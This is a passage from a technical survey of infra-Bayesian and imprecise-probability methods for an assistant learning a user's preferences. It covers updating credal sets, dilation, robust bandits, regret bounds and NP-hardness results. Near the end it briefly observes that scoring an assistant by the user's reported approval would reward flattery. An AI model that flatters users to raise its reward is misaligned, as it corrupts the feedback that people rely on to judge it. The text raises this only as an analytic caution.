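The first part removes the excluded outcomes without scaling up the others. The second adds to the offset whatever the excluded outcomes contributed to the expected payoff.

In the urn example, each pair starts with probabilities of 1/3, β and 2/3 − β for red, black and yellow, and an offset of 0. After "not yellow", the measure still gives 1/3 to red and β to black. The offset becomes 2/3 − β, which is the probability of yellow multiplied by the 1 that yellow would have paid.

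| Bet | Value for a given β | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 + (2/3 − β) = 1 − β | 1/3 |
| Black | β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3 | 2/3 |

These are the values from the original plan, so the assistant still bets on black. The last step shifts and rescales the values so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1, which is already true here.

A Bayesian can ignore the offset because, with only one distribution, it adds the same number to every option and leaves their ranking unchanged. Rescaling then gives Bayes' rule. With a set of distributions, the offset differs between members and can change which one is the worst case.

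### Beliefs that depend on the payoffs

If yellow pays 0, the offset stays at 0. Red is then worth 1/3, black is worth 0 in the worst case, and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1/3. Rescaling so that the guaranteed payoff is worth 1 multiplies everything by 3, so red is worth 1 and black 0. Red was worth 1/3 after the same evidence when yellow paid 1. Because red's value depends on what yellow pays, the assistant could not report either figure as a probability of red to someone with different goals.

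Hanany and Klibanoff use ordinary probabilities instead of offsets. Their assistant discards some members of the set and applies Bayes' rule to the rest. To keep the plan for black, it can keep only members that now give black a probability of at least 1/2, and to keep the plan for red, only those that give red at least 1/2. A member that gives each exactly 1/2 would work for both plans. But suppose the assistant can also choose to receive 0.6 whenever the ball is not yellow. This option does not change either plan, but to prefer black to it after the update, every remaining member must give black at least 0.6, and to prefer red, every one must give red at least 0.6. No distribution does both, so the updated beliefs must depend on the decision problem.

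*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* reaches a similar result for both maximin and minimax regret. When a maximin or minimax-regret plan forms an equilibrium in a game against an opponent who picks the prior, it is also the best plan for a Bayesian with that "least favourable" prior. Updating this prior by Bayes' rule preserves the plan. The prior follows from the payoffs and need not be anyone's opinion. In the urn, for example, β can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3 if yellow pays 1, but at most 1/3 if yellow pays 0. The paper therefore suggests updating the least favourable prior on the evidence and asking whether a reasonable person would act on the result. If not, they may abandon the plan, like a regulator who rejects a drug even though its trial met every published condition.

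Suppose the user values an evening at home at 1 on Monday, but on Tuesday, after saying that they are going out, decides that it would have been worth 0. An assistant that kept only the updated pairs still books the picnic, because its offsets contain Monday's valuation. An assistant that recalculates from the original set with Tuesday's valuation books the concert. So the assistant needs to store the original set and all the evidence. The designer still has to decide which day's values count, because the update keeps the assistant consistent with a plan but gives no reason to hold the user to Monday's plan.

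### Evidence that makes a belief less precise

Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, discuss a fair coin and a fight between a boxer and a wrestler whose chances of winning are completely unknown. A witness to both events reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. If the two events are independent, this report changes the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the boxer's chance of winning, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the witness had reported the opposite, the probability of heads would equal the wrestler's chance of winning, which is just as uncertain.

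This is called dilation, where the range for some event gets wider whatever the evidence turns out to be. Dilation can lead to worse decisions. Suppose that after the report the assistant can take either a ticket that pays 1 on heads or a certain 0.4. In advance, a plan to take the ticket is worth 0.5. An assistant that conditions every distribution values the ticket at 0 after either report, so it always takes the 0.4 and does worse than if it had ignored the witness. The infra-Bayesian update includes the ticket's value under the other report in the offset. Before rescaling, the ticket is still worth 0.5, while switching to the 0.4 is worth only 0.2 in the worst case, so the assistant keeps to its plan.

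Gong and Meng compare conditioning every distribution, which they call the generalized Bayes rule, with two alternatives. Dempster's rule computes an event's new upper probability by dividing the highest probability of the event together with the evidence by the highest probability of the evidence. The Geometric rule computes the new lower probability the same way, using the lowest probabilities instead. Dempster's rule leaves the coin at 1/2 but also puts the boxer's chance at exactly 1/2. Gong and Meng call this contraction, and it is just as odd, since every possible report produces the same precise belief.

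Both alternatives, Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule, can also cause a sure loss. Suppose one of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be spared, each with probability 1/3. A guard truthfully names B or C as a prisoner who will be executed. If A will be spared, the guard can name either, and nobody knows how the guard would choose. The generalized Bayes rule then puts A's chance of being spared between 0 and 1/2. Whichever name the guard gives, Dempster's rule changes A's chance from 1/3 to exactly 1/2, and the Geometric rule changes it to exactly 0.

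Someone who follows Dempster's rule would pay 0.60 beforehand for a ticket that pays 1 if A is executed, since they value it at 2/3. After the guard speaks, they would pay 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if A is spared, since they now value that ticket at 1/2. The two tickets cost 1.05 in total and together pay exactly 1, so the buyer loses 0.05 whether or not A is executed.

Dempster's rule corresponds to the infra-Bayesian update with g fixed at 1, and the Geometric rule to the update with g fixed at 0, whatever the excluded outcomes would have paid. In the urn, Dempster's rule therefore preserves the plan when yellow pays 1 but not when yellow pays 0. Hanany and Klibanoff make the same criticism of Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximum-likelihood rule, which conditions only the distributions that made the evidence most likely and agrees with Dempster's rule in cases like this one. An assistant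 that considers both tickets in its plan and uses the actual payoffs would not buy both, because buying neither guarantees 0.

*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* shows that the generalized Bayes rule never causes a sure loss but is the most prone to dilation of the three rules. It also leaves complete ignorance unchanged. If the user's credence in a claim could be anything from 0 to 1, it still could be after evidence favouring the claim by 100 to 1. If the range starts at 0.01 to 0.99, the same evidence raises it to about 0.50 to 0.9999. A designer who uses this rule therefore has to exclude the extremes before the evidence arrives.

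### Making the credal set rectangular

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed keeping ordinary conditioning and restricting the credal set instead. A distribution over what the assistant will observe and what is true consists of the probability of each observation and the probabilities of everything else given that observation. A credal set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that can be formed by combining these parts from any of its members. The assistant can then find the worst case separately for each observation, so the plan that is best in advance remains best at each step.

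The urn's credal set is not rectangular, because β determines both the chance of yellow and the proportion of black to red. To make it rectangular, the designer would let the chance of "not yellow" vary from 1/3 to 1 and, independently, let black's share of that chance vary from 0 to 2/3. The probability of red could then be anything from 1/9 to 1, although everyone knows that a third of the balls are red. Because that probability could be 1, the plan to bet on black guarantees nothing, while the plan to bet on red still guarantees 1/3. The assistant therefore plans to bet on red and does so. It is consistent, but only because it has discarded the known proportion of red balls, and it gives up the 2/3 that the plan to bet on black guaranteed under the original set.

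Conditioning every prior in the set can discard knowledge in the same way without the designer noticing. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, shows that when all the priors agree on how likely each observation is, conditioning each of them is equivalent to planning with an enlarged set of this kind. In Lim's example, an official must approve or reject a policy. Its effect in a study population was either −2 or 2, with equal probability. Its effect in the official's own population is within 1 of the study effect, and the official believes this local effect is zero on average. A test identifies the study effect correctly with probability p.

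If the official always approves, the expected loss is 0 under every prior in the set. But suppose the official looks for the worst case after each test result. After a bad result, the worst prior is one with average effects of −3 and 3, and after a good result, it is one with averages of −1 and 1. The worst-case losses then average 2p − 1, or 0.8 for a test that is right 90% of the time, so the official rejects the policy. A more accurate test makes the same action look worse because the calculation combines two priors that cannot both be correct.

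Lim concludes that conditioning every belief in the set is justified only if the worst belief within each group of possibilities that the data cannot tell apart can vary independently of the other groups. The belief that the effect is zero on average breaks this condition, because it makes what can be believed about one group depend on the others. An assistant's knowledge about a user often has the same form. For example, it may know how often they want to go out overall but not how that depends on their mood.

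*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* proposes a compromise in which the decision-maker assigns probabilities to what they will observe, chooses any worst-case method to use after each observation, and plans backwards from those later choices. This resembles Kosoy's game between a user's successive selves. The assistant doesn't need a prior over everything that might be true, but it must predict how often the user will give each answer.

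### Updates that change from day to day

All these methods assume that the assistant knows how each piece of evidence should change the range. If a user trusts forecasts one week and ignores them the next, the way they update their beliefs has changed. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (Caprio, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds that hold for any sequence of updates drawn from a given family.

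The designer first fixes a smallest credal set A and a largest one B. Every update in the family must turn a set between A and B into a set that is also between them. If one set contains another, it must still do so after the same update is applied to both. Caprio and colleagues build two envelopes from the family. The lower envelope of a set is the intersection of the results of all the possible updates, and the upper envelope is the smallest closed convex set containing them all.

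After any n updates, in any order, the assistant's credal set contains the result of applying the lower envelope n times to A, and lies inside the result of applying the upper envelope n times to B. This follows by induction, since the result of each update lies between the envelopes and the next update preserves the ordering. If the envelopes are also continuous, every sequence of updates approaches the same limiting interval of sets, at a rate that does not depend on the sequence.

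Suppose the assistant starts with a range of 0 to 1 for the user's credence in dry weather. Each day, every credence in the range moves towards 0.6 by between 10% and 50% of the remaining distance. After n days, the widest possible range is 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ. After 10 days this is about 0.39 to 0.74, so the assistant cannot yet choose between the outdoor event and the indoor one, which is worth 0.5. From day 18 the whole range is above 0.5, so the assistant can book outdoors without knowing how the user's belief moved on any particular day.

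A user whose credence really drifts is harder to cover. Suppose it moves halfway towards 0.3 on some days and halfway towards 0.7 on others. No credence stays unchanged under both updates, so there is no suitable set A. The designer can work around this by adding the value 0.5 to the range after every update and filling in the gap. The envelopes then settle at the single value 0.5 and the range from 0.3 to 0.7. The assistant knows roughly where the range will end up, but still can't choose between the bookings.

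Caprio and colleagues have another theorem, for continuous-time processes, that does not require a smallest set. It applies if every possible process brings different starting distributions together at or above some fixed exponential rate. The credal set that allows for switching among all the processes then converges to a single limit, wherever it starts. For a continuous-time version of the drifting user, that limit is again the range from 0.3 to 0.7.

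These theorems would let an assistant track a user without assigning probabilities to the ways the user might change. The designer must still know the family, and the bound would no longer hold after a single change of mind outside it. The theory includes no actions or payoffs, so it gives no regret bound. Its credal sets have no offsets, so it also doesn't prevent the reversal in the urn example.

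### Testing an infra-Bayesian agent

The program by Aryal and colleagues is the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent stores only the corners of its set of pairs, which is enough because the update before rescaling is linear and creates no new corners. At each step, it computes the worst-case value of every policy on a list, follows the best one, and updates. With one pair, its choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent in four test environments, as the theory predicts.

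In one test, action 1 had a success rate between 0.3 and 0.7, and action 2 had one between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could reset the rates before every step, so past results gave no information about the next one. The infra-Bayesian agent always took action 2 and had lower worst-case regret than the Bayesian agents, but each of those agents was certain of one extreme combination of rates. A uniform prior also favours action 2, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, so the test does not show that every reasonable prior leads to a worse choice. The infra-Bayesian agent would also have stayed with action 2 if action 1 had kept succeeding, which is sensible against an adversary but wasteful with a user whose beliefs have stopped changing.

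Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor responds to the agent's policy before the agent acts. The agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1. The closed box contains $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Taking it alone is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly both above and below that threshold. Some users also respond to what they expect an assistant to do, but the agent in this test knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

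The trap bandit does involve learning, because the agent doesn't know which option pays 1 with probability 0.7 and which pays 1 with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-looking option also occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over which option is which, but not over whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents assign a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 to the world being risky. Greedy agents take the option with the highest expected value, while Thompson sampling agents pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act as if it were true.

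| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
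| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Regret here is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world. In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did no better than the greedy Bayesian with the right prior.

The figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which the trapped option causes a catastrophe once in every 100 tries. Each try then lowers expected reward by 9.6, so the median infra-Bayesian agent tried the trap once, while the median greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior tried it about 63 times. In a safe world, each use of the worse option lowers expected reward by 0.4, so an agent that used it in 99 of 100 rounds would have a regret of 39.6.

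On the same figures, the better-looking option gains 0.4 per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so it is worth taking only if the chance of a risky world is below 4%. A Bayesian with a prior of 0.05 would also have avoided it, despite being almost as wrong about the mostly risky worlds as one with a prior of 0.01. In this test, therefore, the infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage over designers who are confident that danger is rare. If they are right, the agent forgoes nearly all of the available gain by being cautious, but reduces the catastrophe rate from 0.015 to zero.

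Aryal and colleagues report that their regret bounds grow linearly with the number of rounds, so the bounds do not guarantee that the agent will eventually learn to serve a user, even one who has stopped changing.

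## Learning limits on the user's behaviour instead of a full model

Aryal and colleagues told their agent in advance how far the success rates could vary. An assistant new to its user has to learn such limits from experience. It can do this with a list of robust models, hypotheses that assign each action a credal set (a set of probability distributions over outcomes) instead of a single distribution. A robust model can be true of a user even if it leaves most of their behaviour unspecified. Realizability is therefore much easier to satisfy, because the list needs to include only a true constraint on the user's behaviour, not a true description of all of it.

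### Two numbers about a town

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a learner that sets a town's traffic lights. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Residents may prefer the beach or the cinema on a given day for reasons nobody can predict, such as the weather, the films or the lights themselves. But the expected total of their trips and the expected traffic on the third road are both fixed, unknown numbers. The learner counts the trips each day and tries to keep the total waiting time short.

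Here the learner needs to find out two numbers, but not why people go to the beach. If it gives both junctions the same timings, the expected waiting time depends only on those two numbers, however the residents divide their trips. An assistant could similarly learn how often a user goes out in the evening without predicting where they will want to go.

A designer could instead keep an ordinary model and accept an extra loss proportional to how badly it fits. If the misfit adds a loss of 0.05 a day, the assistant loses an extra 500 over 10,000 days, and the daily average never falls. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) object that guarantees of this kind typically require the model to fit well in every situation, while realistic approximations tend to fit badly in some.

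### The game and its promise

Kosoy's problem is now called the robust bandit problem. Before the first round, nature fixes a true hypothesis h* from a list that the assistant knows, without revealing which one it is. ("Nature" stands for whatever determines the outcomes, which here is the user.) Each round then has four steps:

1. The assistant chooses an action x.
2. Nature picks any distribution in the credal set h*(x).
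3. The assistant observes an outcome y, which chance selects from that distribution.
4. The assistant receives the reward r(x, y), where r is a known function.

Nature may base its pick on everything that has happened so far, so the game covers non-oblivious users. Let v(x) be the lowest expected reward that any distribution in h*(x) gives, and let V* be the highest v(x) of any action. This is the maximin value of the true hypothesis, and

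regret = T × V* − the assistant's expected total reward

Suppose the assistant can either brief the user before it acts or act at once, and the user then gives an approval score between 0 and 1. The true constraint is that mean approval after briefing is at least 0.6, whatever has happened before. There is no constraint on the score if the assistant acts at once. The guaranteed value is therefore 0.6 for briefing and 0 for acting at once, so V* is 0.6. If regret is at most C√T, the assistant's expected total over 10,000 rounds is at least 6,000 − 100C, or 5,500 if C is 5. This bound holds however mean approval after briefing varies above 0.6, even if it depends on what the assistant did last week.

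Suppose that approval after a briefing actually averages 0.9. An assistant that always briefed would earn about 9,000, but the guarantee is still only 6,000 − 100C. The guarantee can be higher if the list contains stronger hypotheses, because several may be true at once. If mean approval is 0.9 every day, both "at least 0.6" and "at least 0.9" are true. Appel and Kosoy point out that an assistant with low regret against every hypothesis on the list does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, which here is 9,000 − 100C. But a lower bound has to hold in every round. If mean approval is 0.6 on one day in ten and about 0.93 on the others, the average is still 0.9, but no lower bound above 0.6 is true.

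With only two actions, an older method gives a stronger guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that a designer can use Exp3 when there are finitely many actions. Exp3 is a version of Hedge for learners that see only the payoff of the action they chose. Its regret against the best fixed action is of order √T, so it would earn close to 9,000 from either of these users. Robust models are useful when there are too many actions to try separately and similar actions can have very different results. For instance, a slightly longer red light might make many drivers change their route at once.

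### Why the comparator is so modest

The maximin value is a weaker comparator than the best action in hindsight, which is the action the assistant would pick if it could replay the whole record. Kosoy describes this as the trade-off for making weaker assumptions. When each round is an episode of several steps, low regret against the stronger comparator can be unattainable.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove this with a kind of combination lock. In each of K episodes, the learner sets H two-way switches one after another, and it gets the high reward only if all of them match a fixed hidden combination. After each switch the learner sees a signal, but the opponent scrambles the signals afresh in every episode, so they give no hint about whether the switch was right. The learner can only try whole combinations, and there are 2^H of them. Regret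 against the best policy in hindsight is therefore at least of order

min{√(2^H × K), K}

With 20 switches, regret grows in proportion to K until on the order of a million episodes have passed. The maximin comparator does not require the learner to find the combination, because the opponent could have changed it in every episode, and no policy can then guarantee doing better than guessing.

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) has a simpler example, in which the learner watches a series of fair coin tosses and then guesses the final one. The learner is right half the time on average, whatever it does. A policy chosen in hindsight can do better by memorising what followed each series, because most series occur only once in a long enough game. With 12 tosses per episode, the learner's regret against such a policy is at least 250 after 1,000 episodes. A designer loses little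 by giving up the comparison with a policy that has only memorised coin tosses, but loses more in the case of the user who approves at 0.9.

### How much a belief can hide

Appel and Kosoy give a general method for learning with robust models. It needs a way to measure whether the assistant's current belief conflicts with a hypothesis. An ordinary distance between sets won't do, because a belief that approval is exactly 0.8 does not conflict with the hypothesis "at least 0.6", although the two are far from identical. They use a one-sided distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ:

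D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of the smallest D(μ, ν) for any ν in Φ

The distance from Ψ to Φ is zero when Ψ lies inside Φ. D is the Hellinger distance, whose square is half the sum of (√μ(y) − √ν(y))² over all outcomes y. Suppose the user either approves or disapproves, and each set restricts the probability of approval. The squared distance from "exactly 0.8" to "at least 0.6" is 0. In the other direction it is 0.106, because "at least 0.6" also allows approval with probability 1. From "exactly 0.5" to "at least 0.6" it is 0.005.

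The next ingredient is the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for hypotheses that give precise probabilities. It measures how much the assistant might be losing in ways that its own observations would not reveal. Appel and Kosoy's "fuzzy" version is

dec(ε) = min over p, max over w, of E[V_M − f(a)], subject to E[D²(B(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε²

Here p is the probability distribution over the assistant's action a, and B is the assistant's current belief. V_M is the maximin value of hypothesis M, and f(a) is the reward the assistant expects from a under B. The weights w on the hypotheses add up to at most 1, and E averages over p and w.

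Suppose B gives the user a 0.5 chance of approving whatever the assistant does, and ε² is 0.001. The only hypothesis is that briefing gets approval at least 60% of the time. If it is true, the assistant's loss, calculated under B, is 0.1 a round. If the assistant always acts at once, it will never learn whether the hypothesis is true, so the full 0.1 counts. If it always briefs, each round reveals a squared distance of 0.005 between the hypothesis and B. The constraint then limits the weight on the hypothesis to about 0.001/0.005 = 0.2, so only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 counts.

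If we add a second hypothesis, that acting at once gets approval at least 60% of the time, always briefing would leave it untested and the coefficient would again be 0.1. Splitting the rounds equally between the two actions lowers the coefficient to 0.04, the lowest the assistant can achieve. The coefficient therefore gives the assistant a reason to explore, but only where a hypothesis could make exploration worthwhile.

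The algorithm, Estimations to Decisions, repeats this calculation in every round. It takes a belief from an estimator, finds the probabilities p that minimize the coefficient, draws an action from them and observes the outcome. It then drops any hypothesis whose total conflict with the beliefs so far exceeds a limit that a true hypothesis would be very unlikely to reach.

### Beliefs from a betting market

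The estimator is a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has an account, which Appel and Kosoy call a bettor, that holds some share of the total wealth. For each action, the program sets market odds on the outcomes, and these odds are the assistant's belief. If the odds fall outside an account's credal set, that account bets against them.

If the market puts the chance of approval after a briefing at 0.5, the account for "at least 0.6" bets on approval. Its wealth grows by 10% if the user approves and shrinks by 10% if they don't. This is a fair bet at the market's odds, but if the true chance is 0.6, the account gains an average of 2% per bet.

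The program chooses the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. No account can then profit for long, because it would end up with more than the total wealth. A true hypothesis's account would profit whenever the odds were far from that hypothesis's credal set, so the odds can't be far from it often. With k hypotheses, the squared distances between the odds and a true hypothesis add up to at most ln(2k/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, however many rounds there are. Appel and Kosoy note that this bound is close to the corresponding one for Bayesian updating.

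A market that is accurate in this sense can still overestimate rewards. Suppose briefing gets approval 70% of the time and the market keeps estimating 90%. Both figures are consistent with "at least 0.6", so the account for that hypothesis has nothing to bet against, and the assistant keeps expecting more than it gets. One further account, the pessimistic bettor, prevents this by betting in every round that the reward will be lower than the market's estimate.

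Over 10,000 rounds, an overestimate of 0.2 makes the pessimistic account grow by about 0.17% a round. That account starts with nearly half the wealth, so it can at most double, and the overestimate can last for only about 420 rounds. The designer doesn't have to know whether the user's surprises will be good or bad, because the market loses money on disappointments and pleasant surprises need no correction.

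### What the theorem costs

Let β be the limit on the estimator's total conflict with a true hypothesis, and α the limit on its total overestimate of reward. Each holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Appel and Kosoy's main theorem is

regret ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

and dec(ε) is now the coefficient for the least favourable belief. For the betting market, β is ln(2k/δ) and α is √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

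For the two hypotheses about briefing and acting at once, with 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.001, the coefficient is about 0.057, which contributes 1,140 to the bound. The overestimate adds 540 and the chance of failure adds 20, so the bound is 1,700. This reduces the guarantee of 6,000 − 100C to about 4,300, less than the 5,000 that a user who approved half the time would give. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 19,000, or 3% of the 600,000 that the floor guarantees.

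Appel and Kosoy also prove lower bounds, which limit how well any algorithm can do, but these do not match the upper bounds. The comparison below ignores constants, logarithmic factors and the difficulty of estimation.

| dec(ε) shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret | Both after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | does not apply | 100 |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) | 1,000 and 100 |
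| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) | 2,150 and 1,000 |

The gap leaves the exact rate unknown, but we can still tell whether learning is possible. If the coefficient shrinks like some power of ε and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T, regret grows like T raised to a power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm achieves regret of that form.

In robust linear bandits, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the expected outcome must satisfy. For these bandits, the theorem gives regret of order √T. The bound is proportional to the number of parameters in a hypothesis, whereas Kosoy's earlier bound was proportional to the square of that number.

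The method also covers robust decision processes, in which each round is an episode of H steps and nature chooses from a credal set at every step. With S states, A actions and a scale on which an episode is worth at most 1, regret is of order

H × √(S³AT)

Tian and colleagues had proved a rate of T^(2/3) for games of this kind. The new √T rate is eventually better, but its leading factor is large. With 5 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is about 316√T. It exceeds the greatest possible loss for the first 100,000 episodes and the old bound for about the first 40 million. The algorithm of Tian and colleagues also runs quickly, unlike Appel and Kosoy's.

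### Comparing with the worst that happened

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, explain that the older methods stay at the slower rate because they learn the value of each later situation by averaging past results, and the average lags behind a change. Suppose a situation gives no loss for 900 rounds and then a loss of 1 in each of the next 100. The running averages over those 100 rounds add up to only about 5, so the learner choosing the earlier steps barely responds to a total loss of 100. Giving more weight to recent results makes the learner respond sooner but also makes it more sensitive to noise.

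Their algorithm instead keeps a large set of guesses about the value of every situation and judges each guess by the results of whole episodes. Its regret over K episodes is of order √K against a stronger comparator, which considers only the behaviour the opponent actually showed at each state. If the user always approves of briefings at 0.9, this comparator is 0.9, even though the user was free to drop to 0.6. If the user drops to 0.6 on one day in ten, the comparator is still 0.6.

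Liu and colleagues call theirs the first worst-case bound of this order for such games, although Appel and Kosoy had already reached √T for robust decision processes. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, nature may respond to the action just taken, whereas in Liu and colleagues' game the players move at the same time, so a learner can gain by randomizing. Liu and colleagues' algorithm is also impractical, since with 5 steps, 10 states in total and 1,000 episodes it may have to track as many as 10³⁷ guesses.

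### A learner that a computer can run

Kosoy and Pathak looked for a case in which a computer can do the work in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size and the number of rounds. In their case, actions x and outcomes y are points in two balls (in any number of dimensions), and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis requires the expected outcome to satisfy

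Cy + Bx + d = 0

where the matrices B and C and the vector d are unknown to the assistant. They also assume that these equations never describe a line or plane that only grazes the ball of outcomes. If a line touches a circle of radius 1 at a single point, moving it inwards by 0.01 lets in a whole chord of length 0.28, so a tiny error about the constraint could greatly change the worst case.

Their simpler learner keeps a record, in the form of an ellipsoid, of the combinations of action and average outcome that nature has shown so far. It works in blocks of n rounds and repeats one action throughout each block:

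1. If some action has no possible outcome inside the ellipsoid, the learner tries that action.
2. Otherwise it picks the action whose worst outcome inside the ellipsoid is best.
3. At the end of the block it averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to take in the new direction.

The learner is optimistic, because the ellipsoid leaves out anything that nature could do but has not yet done. If the average over a block of n rounds falls inside the ellipsoid, the reward was about as good as the learner expected, with a loss of at most about 1/√n per round due to noise in the average. If the average falls outside, the block may have gone badly, but the learner has discovered something new about nature and enlarges the ellipsoid. Each enlargement multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows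 only like the logarithm of n. Total regret over T rounds is therefore about n + T/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the best block length is about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, blocks of 10,000 give regret on the order of 10,000.

The learner never has to discover the whole constraint. If a user could become hostile to briefings but never does, the assistant loses nothing by not knowing that this could happen.

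Waiting for the end of every block wastes rounds when an action is obviously going badly. The improved learner uses a penalty instead of a sharp boundary. Let p(x, y) measure how far the pair (x, y) lies from what nature has shown before. The learner picks the action with the highest value of

min over y of [r(x, y) + λ × p(x, y)]

and ends the block as soon as n × p(x, average outcome so far) reaches 1. A very surprising average ends the block after a few rounds, while an unsurprising one lets it continue. A block of n rounds then costs about λ + n/λ, and there are only about log T blocks, so λ = √T gives regret of order √T, or about 1,000 over a million rounds. Apart from logarithms, no learner can improve on this rate, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra then improved it to √T.

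### Small changes that make the problem hard

Kosoy and Pathak also show that slightly more general versions are NP-hard. A fast learner for any of them would yield a fast, possibly randomized, algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and few computer scientists expect such an algorithm to exist.

| Change to the setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Outcomes form a simplex (non-negative numbers that add up to 1) | NP-hard |
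| Actions form a simplex | Easy, by running Exp3 on its corners |
| Actions form a general polytope, such as a cube | NP-hard |
| The matrix C depends on the action | NP-hard |

The row on simplex outcomes matters most for an assistant, because the probabilities of several possible answers form a simplex. If a user wants either the beach, the cinema or an evening at home, the probabilities of the three options add up to 1. A yes-or-no answer still fits the easy case, since its probability lies on a line segment, which is a one-dimensional ball. A cube of actions is also common, because it arises whenever an assistant controls several settings, each with its own minimum and maximum.

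All three hard cases are hard even when the assistant knows the true hypothesis and only has to find the best action. For simplex outcomes, Kosoy and Pathak turn any network into a bandit problem in which the best guaranteed reward is proportional to √M, where M is the largest number of links that can run between the two groups when the network is split in two. Finding M is a well-known NP-hard problem. These results describe how computation grows with the size of the problem, so a user with three possible answers may still be manageable.

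Learning can be hard even when the assistant knows how to act on each hypothesis. Suppose an assistant invites 10 of a user's 100 friends to dinner each week, and its reward is the share of pairs among the guests who get along. Under each hypothesis, a particular group of 10 friends all get along with one another, and any other pair may or may not. An assistant that knew the true hypothesis would invite those 10. Suppose instead that the assistant only gets a complete list each week of which pairs get along, and the list is always the same. Every group of 10 who all get along is consistent with the list, and to keep its regret low the assistant must find one such group among about 17 trillion possible groups. This is the clique problem, which is also NP-hard.

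### How well a fickle user fits

The reward in these theorems must be computable from the action and the observed outcome. The booking example meets this condition if the user honestly reports their credence in dry weather each evening. An outdoor booking is then worth the reported credence, and an indoor one is worth 0.5. But if the credence can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the maximin value is 0.5, so an assistant that always books indoors has no regret even though it learns nothing. The theorems give a useful guarantee only if the user has some reliable tendency for the assistant to discover.

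For most decisions there is no such formula. Kosoy's game scores an action by what the user believes will follow from it, including the choices of their later selves, and the assistant does not observe that value. None of these papers bounds the sum of Bellman errors in her game, so someone still has to prove that their results extend to a user's beliefs. Replacing the unobserved value with the user's reported approval would meet the conditions of the theorems, but it would also reward the assistant for flattery.

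The constraint must also hold in every round. If briefing fails completely on a random 1% of days, the floor falls only from 0.6 to 0.594, but if the user can choose which days it fails, the floor is 0, because the hypothesis allows it to fail every day. Dynamic regret bounds let the user's standards change and become weaker the more they do, whereas here the hypothesis has to be wide enough from the start to cover every change.

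Users who react to the assistant fit the game better, though the guarantee for them can be weak. For example, the user who comes to want whichever kind of event they keep going to still wants an outdoor event at least 40% of the time and an indoor one at least 20%, whatever came before. Over 1,000 days, the assistant is therefore guaranteed 400 matches minus the regret bound, which is less than half of the 800 it would get by always booking outdoor events.

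If a floor holds after every history, the assistant also can't do lasting damage. If one clumsy message in the first week could make the user reject all later briefings, the true floor for briefing would be 0. In robust decision processes, actions can have consequences within an episode, but the next episode starts afresh.

### When things go better than promised

David Matolcsi concluded in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* that the theory's general guarantees were "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. Low regret against every hypothesis on a list does not guarantee sensible behaviour when none of them explains what happens. A classical learner may have a "failure mode", a sequence of observations that makes it act absurdly for as long as the sequence continues. If the sequence is very unlikely under every hypothesis, the failure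 adds almost nothing to regret.

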